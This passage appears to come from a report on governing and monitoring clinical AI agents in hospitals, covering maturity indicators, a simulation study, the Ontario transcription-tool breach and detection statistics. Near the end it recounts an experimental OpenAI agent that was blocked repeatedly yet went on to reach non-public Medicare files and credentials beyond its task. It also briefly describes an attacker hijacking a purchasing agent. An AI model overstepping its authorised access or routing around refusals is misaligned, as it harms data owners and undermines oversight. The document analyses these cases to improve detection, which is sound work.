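AI can do some of the reviewing, since software can check every order without getting tired, and there is some evidence that this helps. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage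 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it did not measure how much the other models' ratings contributed.

A capable AI assistant does not guarantee better human review, however. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check, as when it marks a spot on an image. A full diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning to check as to make. If this is right, an AI reviewer should point to the lab result that conflicts with an order, because a clinician can check that more easily than a bare verdict that the order is unsafe.

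A hospital that adds an AI reviewer also has to measure that reviewer's catch rate and false-override rate, using mistakes the hospital's own agent makes. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make the same errors as the systems they judge. If the agent and the AI reviewer both misread scanned lab reports, the reviewer will miss the agent's errors in those cases.

The hospital also needs to measure how often clinicians catch errors that the AI reviewer missed, because adding the AI can lower the combined catch rate. Suppose clinicians catch 71% of errors unaided but only 39% of those the AI fails to flag, as in the breast-screening figures, and suppose they reject every error it flags. If the AI flags a share f of all errors, the combined catch rate is f + 0.39(1 − f), which exceeds 71% only when f is above about 52%. An AI reviewer that flagged 80% of errors would raise the combined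 rate to about 88%, while one that flagged 40% would lower it to about 63%. The break-even point could be quite different for other clinical tasks, such as reviewing drug orders.

Random assignment can show whether AI review improves the final result. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) paused agents before each batch of tool calls ran and sent the batch to an AI reviewer with a probability of one half. The reviewer could approve the batch or replace it with a different action. The agents worked on a simulated phone, so no one was at risk. A hospital could apply the same method to low-risk orders, with a clinician still approving every order, and compare how many errors remain after the clinician's review with and without the AI reviewer.

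## Measuring an institution's control over its agents

A hospital can test every agent carefully, train its reviewers well and still lose track of the agents it runs. An agent's owner may change jobs, a pilot project may end while its login keeps working, or a vendor may replace the underlying model overnight. To notice such problems, a hospital needs measures that cover all its agents together.

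### What an institution has to know

An institution needs to know which agents exist, who is responsible for each, what data and systems each can reach, what each has done, and how fast staff can withdraw its access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a project with similar aims. The project would help organisations tell agents from human users, control their rights, link each agent to the person it acts for, log its actions and trace the data it uses. The draft leaves open how to restrict an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

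Organisations often give agents too much access, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Even a complete log may therefore not show whether the person behind a request was entitled to make it. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the refill agent.

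### Seven indicators and four levels

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes a framework called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM). It has seven indicators, with limits for four levels of maturity. Credentials are the keys or tokens an agent uses to log in to other systems.

| Indicator | Level 1 (ad hoc) | Level 2 (managed) | Level 3 (integrated) | Level 4 (optimised) |
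|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner: agents with an accountable owner in the registry | <50% | ≥80% | ≥95% | ≥99% |
| Credential revocation: median time to cancel access after an agent's retirement or change of scope | >30 days | ≤14 days | ≤7 days | ≤48 hours |
| Tool calls logged: calls with a recorded decision to allow or deny, and the policy version | <25% | ≥60% | ≥85% | ≥95% |
| Orphan agents: agents running with no current owner or approval | >20% | ≤10% | ≤5% | ≤2% |
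| PHI minimisation: workflows limited to the minimum necessary patient data | <40% | ≥60% | ≥80% | ≥95% |
| Control drift: agents whose policy, model, instructions or settings differ from the approved version | >30% | ≤15% | ≤8% | ≤3% |
| Incidents: events tied to agents' behaviour, per agent per month | >0.15 | ≤0.10 | ≤0.05 | ≤0.02 |

A hospital reaches a level only if it meets all seven limits. Prakash and colleagues variously describe the limits as expert-derived values, regulatory expectations, assumptions and simulation parameters. They offer no evidence that hospitals which miss a limit have more harmful events. HIPAA's access and audit rules do not require controls specific to agents.

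The framework groups its controls into five layers:

- a registry that gives each agent an identity, an owner and a defined scope
- a mediation layer that settles conflicts between agents, so that a discharge-planning agent cannot override a medication-safety agent while a clinical risk is unresolved
- a memory layer that restricts which patient data an agent can retrieve and how long it keeps them
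- a guardrail layer that checks each action against the hospital's policy and can block the action or shut the agent down
- a lifecycle layer that gives each agent an expiry date and cancels its credentials when it retires.

The expiry date is particularly useful because it stops an agent that everyone has forgotten, whereas an ordinary login keeps working until someone closes it.

### Owners, orphans and agents nobody has listed

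Suppose a hospital's registry lists 40 agents and names an owner for 36 of them, or 90%, which is enough for Level 2. Three of those owners have left the hospital, and the other four agents never had an owner. That makes seven orphan agents, or 17.5%, which is too many for Level 2. The hospital can find such cases by comparing the registry with its staff list every month.

Both percentages leave out agents that are missing from the registry. The hospital can estimate how many are missing by searching its network independently of the registry. Suppose the search finds 30 agents, including 24 of the 40 in the registry. It has found 60% of the registered agents. If it finds unregistered agents equally well, the 30 it found are 60% of the total, so the hospital has about 50 agents. Counting the ten unregistered agents, which have no recorded owner or approval, lowers the share with a named owner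 to 72% and raises the share of orphans to 34%.

The hospital's scores have worsened even though its control over its agents has not, so a manager whose bonus depends on those scores has a reason not to search for unregistered agents. The estimate will also be too low if unregistered agents are harder to find, for instance because they run on personal phones.

Unlisted agents appear to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells products for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026)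 reports a health-sector survey in which 72% of respondents said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval.

### Slow revocation and incomplete logs

Along with its median revocation time, a hospital should report the longest delay and the number of retired agents that still have access, because a median can hide the cases that matter most. If a hospital retires eleven agents, cancels the credentials of ten within a day and forgets the last, its median meets the Level 4 limit, but the forgotten agent may still be able to read charts a year later. If the hospital counts only completed revocations, the calculation leaves that agent out.

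The definition for tool calls is stricter than the label because it requires a record of software checking whether the agent was allowed to make the call. A log entry showing that an agent opened a chart does not meet this requirement. An average across all calls can also mislead. If 200 refill requests take 27 calls each, Level 4 permits 270 of the 5,400 calls to go unrecorded, and those could include every order the agent sent.

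PHI minimisation depends on software between the agent and the record that passes on only what the task requires. For a refill, the software might pass on the medication list and thyroid results but withhold psychiatric notes. The indicator counts workflows, so one that exposes every patient's chart counts the same as one that exposes a few phone numbers. A hospital would learn more if it also counted the patients whose data each agent could reach.

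### Control drift

To measure control drift, a hospital needs a saved copy of what it approved. For the refill agent, that copy might list the model, version 12 of the instructions, and permission to draft orders but not send them. Software can compare the running agent with the copy every night. If an engineer grants permission to send orders during a test and forgets to remove it, the comparison will show the change, as long as the saved copy includes permissions.

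Vendors can make this difficult by changing a model without telling their customers. If 15 of the hospital's 40 agents use the same model, one update can raise control drift from zero to 37.5%. The change may be an improvement, as it apparently was when Hyperscribe moved to newer models, but drift still means that the hospital's approval no longer covers the version in use. Somebody then has to test the new version or restore the old one.

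This indicator also won't detect changes in an agent's behavior that occur while its settings stay the same, for instance because its patients have changed. A hospital can also reduce its drift to zero by approving every change after the fact, so drift should include any change that took effect before it was approved.

### Counting incidents per agent

The incident rate divides by the number of agents, so a rarely used agent counts as much as one that answers thousands of calls a day, and a hospital can lower its rate by adding idle agents. Incidents per thousand tasks would be a fairer measure because it accounts for how much the agents are used. A hospital that looks harder for incidents will also report a higher rate.

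Monthly figures are also very unstable in a small fleet. Suppose a hospital has 22 agents and a true rate of 0.12 incidents per agent per month, which is above the Level 2 limit. It will average 2.6 incidents a month. If incidents are independent, it will record two or fewer in about half of months and meet the limit by chance. A hospital of this size needs to judge its rate over a longer period, such as a year.

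### The simulation

No hospital has published results from running the framework, so Prakash and colleagues tested it in a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that repeats a scenario many times with random events. The three simulated hospitals have 150, 400 and 800 beds. They start with 4, 10 and 22 agents and add more each month. Every month, each agent has some chance of each of seven problems: drifting from its approved scope, losing its owner, reading too much patient data, duplicating another agent, losing its vendor's support, conflicting with another agent, and receiving malicious instructions hidden in its input.

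Each hospital is simulated under four conditions: no governance, a registry alone, a generic risk framework, and full UALM. The generic framework is the paper's simplified version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, without automated controls over an agent's lifecycle. The simulation covers six months and was run 1,000 times for each combination of hospital and condition. The table gives the averages for the medium hospital in the sixth month.

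| Indicator | Full UALM | Generic framework | Level 2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | 89.4% | 76.5% | ≥80% |
| Credential revocation | 3.1 days | 15.5 days | ≤14 days |
| Tool calls logged | 86.5% | 54.9% | ≥60% |
| Orphan agents | 6.4% | 12.4% | ≤10% |
| PHI minimisation | 71.7% | 40.5% | ≥60% |
| Control drift | 14.6% | 27.3% | ≤15% |
| Incidents per agent per month | 0.12 | 0.24 | ≤0.10 |

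With about 22 agents by then, the hospital would have two to three incidents a month under UALM and about five under the generic framework. The paper reports a 56% reduction, but a drop from 0.24 to 0.12 incidents per agent per month is a 50% reduction.

### How much of the result was assumed

UALM's advantage comes largely from the assumptions Prakash and colleagues made. They assumed that UALM detects 78–92% of events once it is fully in place, and that the generic framework detects 25–50%. They also assumed how often events happen, and they state that neither set of figures comes from real hospitals.

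Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the simulation's main result. The seven event rates add up to 0.32 per agent per month, before adjustments for riskier agents. In the simulation, UALM detected 62–74% of events, depending on the type, presumably because its controls took months to reach full strength. If every undetected event became an incident, there would be 0.08 to 0.12 incidents per agent per month. The generic framework detected 18–55%, which would leave 0.14 to 0.26. The simulated rates were 0.12 for UALM and 0.24 for the generic framework, both within these ranges.

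All 105 statistical comparisons between conditions were significant at p < 0.001. This adds little evidence, because when a difference is built into a program's assumptions, running the program more times makes that difference more likely to reach significance. The paper therefore puts more weight on the size of the differences, but this also depends on the assumptions.

The checks on the assumptions don't help much either. UALM still reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance when the event rates and the growth in agents were varied. But if all events become 50% more common, incidents rise by about half with or without UALM, so the percentage reduction hardly changes. Varying how well the controls worked made a much bigger difference. When adoption stalled at about 74% of full effectiveness, the rate rose from 0.111 to 0.186.

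The paper concludes that stalled adoption erases about 80% of the benefit, but its figures imply a little under half. Governance cut the rate by 60% to 0.111, so the rate without it was about 0.28. The rate under stalled adoption, 0.186, is still a third below that.

### Maturity levels and early warnings

Only UALM reached Level 2, in 18.5% of runs for the small hospital, 19.5% for the medium and 21.1% for the large. Prakash and colleagues take this as evidence that the levels can distinguish forms of governance. However, they designed both the levels and the conditions. They gave the registry-only condition slow revocation and poor logging, and the generic condition weak controls on patient data and drift, so neither had a realistic chance of reaching Level 2.

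The low pass rate for UALM itself is more informative. In the medium hospital, its average results meet six of the seven Level 2 limits, though only narrowly for drift, and miss the limit on incidents. Even under assumptions that favour the framework, most hospitals would still be at Level 1 after six months. A hospital that narrowly misses one limit also gets the same label as one that fails all seven, so the seven separate figures are more useful to whoever has to fix the problem.

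The authors also tested whether orphan agents and control drift give early warning of incidents. In the condition with no governance, they correlated each indicator with the incident rate a month later. The correlations were about 0.6 in the medium hospital and just over 0.4 in the small one. In the large hospital they were about −0.48, so more orphan agents and greater drift tended to precede lower incident rates. The authors suggest that incidents there had levelled off while both indicators kept rising.

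Even the positive correlations are weak evidence that the number of orphan agents helps predict later incidents. Each six-month run has only five pairs of consecutive months, and two quantities that both rise over time will correlate whether or not one helps predict the other. A hospital still has good reason to remove orphan agents, because nobody is responsible for stopping them, but it should not assume that having few of them means few incidents will follow.

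### Data that could replace the assumptions

A hospital could measure several of the event rates from records it already keeps. Its staff list shows how often agents lose their owners, and saved configurations show how often settings change without approval. The hospital could use EHR access logs, and check a sample by hand, to measure how often agents read more than a task requires.

Measuring detection rates requires deliberate tests, like planting errors to test reviewers. Staff could start a harmless test agent with no owner, change the instructions of another, or retire a third and try its credentials the next day. They would record whether the controls responded and how long it took. Prakash and colleagues call for pilots that measure event rates and the speed of adoption, but measuring detection rates is at least as important, because these rates account for most of the difference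 between the conditions.

Several hospitals could adopt the framework at different times, in random order, to test whether it reduces incidents. Independent reviewers would have to look for incidents in the same way before and after adoption. Otherwise, better detection would raise the number of reported incidents and make the framework look harmful.

### The Ontario meeting agent

On 23 September 2024, physicians at a hospital in Ontario met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, a transcription tool that the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. It then emailed a summary, with access to the transcript, to a list of 65 people. The recording captured the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients discussed.

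The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital, explains how the AI scribe Otter joined a hospital meeting. A physician had left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser never removed him from the meeting invitation. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy. When he installed Otter on his own device in September 2024, it found the meeting link in his personal calendar.

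In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa reports that the hospital had deactivated the physician's work email account, but this did not affect invitations sent to his personal address. Scassa describes the transcription tool Otter as the physician's AI agent because it could join, transcribe and share meetings without his direct involvement. Otter may have followed a fixed routine with little planning, but it acted on patient data without a person approving each step.

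Most of the seven indicators would not have detected the problem. Otter was not in the hospital's registry, so it could not lower the share of agents with a named owner. It had no approved version to drift from, and the hospital's logs of its own agents' tool calls would not have covered it. PHI minimisation applies to workflows the hospital designs, and the hospital had not designed this one. The incident rate would have included the breach, but only after the summary had gone out by email, which was how the hospital discovered the recording.

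The orphan indicator fits better because Otter was running without approval, but it would have counted Otter only if the hospital had looked for agents outside its registry. A network search before the meeting would probably have found nothing, because the physician had installed the tool that month on a personal device. Booth and colleagues also leave this kind of agent out of the initial scope of NIST's project, which excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

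Revocation time is the indicator most closely related to the cause. The physician kept his access to the meeting for about 15 months after his employment ended, while Level 1 begins at more than 30 days. But the framework measures how long it takes to cancel an *agent's* credentials, and this access belonged to a person who had left before the agent was installed. The indicator would have revealed the problem only if the hospital had also applied it to people and counted calendar invitations as access.

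After the breach, the hospital used a firewall to block AI transcription tools on site. This would probably not have stopped a former employee's tool from joining remotely. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff's access, including calendar invitations. It also recommended online waiting rooms for meetings about patients, where the host must admit each participant. A waiting room could have kept Otter out even though the old invitation still worked, if the host had noticed that it didn't belong in the meeting.

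The hospital could also measure what share of the people invited to meetings about patients are no longer on its staff or otherwise entitled to attend, and set a limit of zero. Of the 65 people on the email list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the message or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, though some may have done so after the meeting.

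## Monitoring agents in use and detecting incidents

The Ontario hospital discovered the recording only because the transcription tool emailed a summary to 65 people. Most problems with agents are harder to notice. The quality of an agent's work can decline over months, a serious error can be so rare that no test contains an example, and an agent can do something unauthorised without anyone seeing it.

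### Testing each version of Hyperscribe

Few developers have published results from monitoring a clinical agent in use. Canvas Medical has done so for Hyperscribe, its agent that turns visit audio into chart updates. Shah and colleagues tested its seven versions on 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were generated by an AI model.

Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had produced, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria for a good note. An AI model then scored each of those two notes three times against the rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. The final set had 1,646 rubrics, two per case. For each version of Hyperscribe, the AI model scored ten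 new notes per case.

| Version | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New instructions and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Structured data formats | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate detection for each section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter instructions | 94.3% | 80.0% |

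The median did not rise until the newer models arrived. The three versions before that contained the engineers' own improvements, and all scored slightly below the baseline. The rise from 84% to 95% is therefore good evidence that a fixed set of cases can reveal the effect of a model update, but weak evidence that monitoring made the agent better. The tests also showed that giving simple steps to smaller models, which cut running costs by an estimated 20–30%, did not lower the scores.

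A high median can also hide bad notes. The last version's scores had a standard deviation of about 29 points, which is possible only if a minority of notes scored very low. A hospital would learn more from the share of notes that score below an agreed minimum.

The team's process for accepting rubrics ensures that the AI scorer agreed with the clinician about the best and worst notes, but it does not show that a note scoring 95% is safe to sign. Clinicians found treatment plans, including medication changes and orders for scans, especially hard to turn into criteria, and these are the parts of a note most likely to lead to action.

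### What clinicians reported from live use

Between September and December 2025, clinicians using Hyperscribe with patients left 107 comments. The largest group, 42 comments, was about missing or inadequate chart entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Another 22 were about the controls. For example, one clinician could not stop a paused recording without first resuming it. Scoring the finished notes would not have revealed that problem, so comments are a useful addition to tests.

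From September to December, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share that were positive rose from 14% to 45%. These percentages may come from very few comments. September's match 11 and 2 comments out of 14, and December's match 6 and 9 out of 20, though multiples of these counts would also fit. If the totals were 14 and 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share reporting errors is 49% to 95% in September and 12% to 54% in December.

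The share of clinicians' comments that are complaints can fall without a fall in the error rate. If clinicians send 11 complaints each month while their other comments rise from 3 to 25, complaints fall from 79% to 31% of all comments. To calculate an error rate, the team would need the number of visits and a way to find errors that nobody mentioned.

Commenting was voluntary, and the commenters worked at practices that adopted the tool early, so they may have been unusually keen users. Over three months they also learned how the tool worked, and some gave it custom instructions. Dissatisfied clinicians may have stopped using it. Shah and colleagues reply that the continued comments suggest users had not lost interest. But there was no comparison group of practices that kept the old version, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the repairs.

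The test scores add to this doubt. Shah and colleagues credit new instructions and data formats with reducing complaints, yet similar changes did not raise the median score. Either the test cases leave out much of what clinicians complained about, or complaints fell partly for other reasons. An independent team would be better placed to find out, since Canvas Medical led the study and paid for the clinicians' work on the rubrics.

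The project took 919 clinician hours and about $25,000 of computing. The clinicians' time was worth about $92,000, at the rate of about $100 an hour implied by the paper's costings. Most of that was a one-off cost. Testing a further version costs about $3,600, so it is realistic to repeat the test whenever a vendor changes the underlying model.

Testing an agent on a fixed set of cases does not show how well it handles current patients, so a hospital could also review a random sample of live visits each month. Hyperscribe's clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case. At that rate, reviewing 50 visits a month would take about 15 hours. If five of the 50 contained a significant error, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. A sample of this size could detect a serious decline in performance but not a small one.

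Other studies of AI documentation tools in live use have concentrated on efficiency. Shah and colleagues describe a study by Afshar and colleagues, covering 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits, that measured documentation time and burnout but not the accuracy of the notes. A randomised trial of two AI scribes with 238 physicians also focused mainly on efficiency, though it reported occasional inaccuracies.

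The problems that Canvas Medical's engineers investigated included "cross-patient data contamination", which presumably means that one patient's information appeared in another's chart. They list its cause as unclear. Such an error could put a drug allergy in the wrong chart, but a single case would barely affect a median score.

### Rare harm and the rule of three

If nobody has ever seen the refill agent send an order for the wrong patient, how reassuring that is depends on how many orders someone has checked. If the true rate of such errors is p and the orders are independent, the chance of finding none in n checked orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

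If people review only the first 250 tasks in a pilot and find no errors, the true error rate could still be 1.2%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 tasks without an error. A clinic whose agents handle 30 tasks a day would take 1,000 days to reach that number. A hospital whose agents complete 3,000 a day would take ten days, but checking all 30,000 at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

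A single error raises the number of actions needed. With one error in n actions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 47,000 actions to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the checkers find every error. If they find only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Receiving no complaints is much weaker evidence than finding no errors in checked orders, because nobody knows what share of errors leads to a complaint.

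Hyperscribe's 736 real cases also may not be independent, because they come from only 168 patients. Even if none of the resulting notes had mixed up two patients, the upper limit on the rate of such errors would be 3/736, or about 0.4%, assuming independence. If notes about the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 3/168, or 1.8%. Generating ten notes per case does not solve this, because those notes share the same transcript and chart.

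The count may also have to restart when the agent changes. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, 30,000 orders under the old model provide little evidence about rare errors under the new one. Clinics that run the same version with the same settings can pool their results. Twenty clinics with thirty requests a day each would reach 30,000 in 50 days.

Most hospitals will not be able to show directly that a grave error is rare enough, but they can count the more common failures that precede it. In the earlier example, the refill agent sent levothyroxine without opening the thyroid result in 18 of 200 requests, and four of those orders were wrong. Staff who count the skipped checks can find the fault within days, perhaps before a patient comes to harm. Counting precursors works only for harms whose precursors are known. For example, counting skipped lab checks would not reveal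 that an agent sometimes mixes up two charts.

### A control chart for the refill agent

Error counts vary from week to week even when nothing has changed, so staff need a way to decide which rises to investigate. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a line at its usual level and limits on either side, conventionally three standard deviations away.

Suppose a large clinic reviews 200 randomly chosen orders from the refill agent each week. During a stable period, 4% of them, or an average of eight a week, contained an error. The standard deviation of the weekly count is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.77. The upper limit is 8 + 3 × 2.77, or about 16.3, so the clinic investigates if it finds 17 or more errors in a week.

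| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 orders | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

A manager who compared only weeks 2 and 3 might report that errors had risen by two thirds, but a change of that size is normal. Chance is a less likely explanation for week 8, because a count of 17 or more would occur only about once in 330 weeks if the true error rate were still 4%. Something has probably changed, though the chart does not show what. The vendor may have updated the model, the laboratory may have changed its report format, or the clinic's patients may have become more complicated, as happened to the Epic Sepsis Model's patients in the pandemic.

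The chart detects large changes much faster than small ones. If the true rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the count would reach 17 in about 43% of weeks, so the clinic would usually find out within two or three weeks. A rise to 6% would take ten or eleven weeks to detect on average. Staff can detect smaller changes sooner by also investigating when the count stays above its usual level for a long run, such as eight weeks in a row, but this causes more false alarms.

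An agent can be unsafe even when its chart is steady. If 4% of its orders have always been wrong, the chart will stay within its limits as long as that rate continues. Clinicians still have to decide whether 4% is acceptable.

Weekly counts of very rare events are nearly always zero, so staff can instead record the number of actions between events. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 actions, the chance that a second event follows within 500 actions of the first is about 5%. A gap that short would justify pausing the agent while someone investigates.

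### Incident rates and under-reporting

Incidents per thousand tasks is a fairer measure than incidents per agent, but it can still be misleading. Suppose a hospital records six incidents in 10,000 agent tasks in March and nine in 20,000 in April. The rate fell from 0.60 to 0.45 per thousand tasks, even though the number of incidents rose.

But suppose the extra 10,000 tasks were all appointment reminders, which rarely go wrong, while prescriptions stayed at 2,000 and incidents involving them rose from four to seven. The incident rate for prescriptions would then have risen from 2.0 to 3.5 per thousand in the same month that the overall rate fell. Separate rates for prescriptions, messages and bookings would show this.

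The number of incidents is usually less reliable than the number of tasks, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, realises that an agent was involved, and takes the time to report it. To estimate how many are missing, independent reviewers could examine a random 500 of March's 10,000 tasks. If they found three incidents, the estimated total for the month would be 60, and the six that staff reported would be about one in ten. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, as the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 12 to 174, but it would show that six is almost certainly too low.

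If training persuaded staff to report 30% of incidents instead of 10%, the recorded rate would triple with no change in the agents. A hospital that rewards departments for low incident rates encourages staff to report fewer incidents. The recorded rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the hospital repeats the independent review often enough to know what share of incidents staff report.

Incidents also differ in severity. Shah and colleagues cite Asgari and colleagues, who found a hallucination rate of 1.47% in AI-written medical summaries. Nearly half of the hallucinations were clinically major. Shah and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot leave quality monitoring to complaints and later audits.

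### The agent in the Medicare statistics portal

A well-documented case from Australia shows how long an agent's unauthorised actions can go unnoticed. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), was to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics.

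Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it gained access it should not have had and retrieved both public and non-public files. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still that date in the United States.

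OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at the time. In July, after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI began to review earlier training and testing runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August.

At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the agency reported it to the national cyber security centre the same day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the incident public on 24 September.

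| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to its discovery in the inbox | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From that discovery to confirmation | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From confirmation to public announcement | 15 to 24 September | 9 days |

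The direct harm appears to have been small. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" and says that the data were aggregated medical statistics. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. According to Gibson, the company's later statement still denied that the model had accessed individual patients' records, but acknowledged that it had retrieved credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the incident and for its response.

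### Which clock to use

Time to detection is the time between an agent's harmful or unauthorised act and its discovery by someone responsible. In the Medicare case it was up to 54 days for OpenAI, which was responsible for the agent, and 84 days for Services Australia, which was responsible for the data. A hospital could be in either position, since its agent may enter someone else's system or an outside agent may enter its own. It should therefore specify whose discovery counts. None of the seven control indicators proposed by Prakash and colleagues measures time to detection.

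The 35 hours the agency took to read the email attracted attention, but they made up less than 2% of those 84 days. If OpenAI had detected the access as it happened and told the agency at once, the agency would have known nearly twelve weeks sooner. The inbox was still a weak point. A daily check should not leave a message unread for 35 hours, and the inbox relied on that check even though Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock. A hospital can measure how long outside warnings wait before someone reads them, including those that arrive at night.

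A hospital should also record who found each incident. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that a breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. If outsiders find most of a hospital's incidents, its own monitoring is probably missing others.

The average time to detection can be misleading because it includes only incidents that someone eventually found. Suppose a hospital detects nine incidents after one day each, then searches its old logs and finds a tenth that is 54 days old. The average rises from one day to 6.3 days because the hospital searched more thoroughly. The median stays at one day and does not reflect the old incident. The hospital should also report the longest delay and record which incidents it found by searching old logs.

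Such searches can be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. The following week, it told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents. Any count made in June would presumably have missed many of them.

### Earlier warnings and faster notice

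The Prime Minister of Australia said the agent was blocked repeatedly before it reached the non-public files. Those blocks offered a chance to stop it. A hospital could count the requests that other systems refuse during each of an agent's tasks, and pause the agent when the count passes a limit. Some refusals have harmless causes, such as an administrator forgetting to grant a permission. A control chart of refusals in normal use would help staff choose a limit that does not pause the agent too often.

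In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Coker (2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who argues that if a well-resourced AI laboratory cannot see such behaviour as it happens, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor agents while they run. This is a sensible starting assumption, but monitoring may be easier for a hospital in one respect. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs on a huge variety of tasks, whereas a refill agent does one kind of work. If it requests a psychiatric note or contacts an unfamiliar website, software can recognise at once that this is unusual.

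The 29-day delay between OpenAI's internal record and the email is a different problem. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. Waiting has some justification, since a hasty warning can be wrong and waste the recipient's time, but the email was apparently wrong about the credentials even after 29 days. During the delay, Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is better to send partial information early.

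The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It recommended that the government consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a set time. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the government accepted all the review's recommendations in November, but this created no reporting duty. Hospitals can still set deadlines in their vendor contracts, such as one for a first notice, counted from when the vendor discovers the incident, and a later one for a full account. The hospital could then measure how often vendors meet each deadline and how often the full account corrects the first notice.

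The same review found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind. Officials therefore did not consider its wider implications early on. Something similar could happen in a hospital if the IT department treats an agent's unauthorised access as an ordinary security fault, repairs it and never tells the clinical owner. Measuring how long it takes for the clinical owner to hear of an incident would reveal such cases.

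### Setting a limit for time to detection

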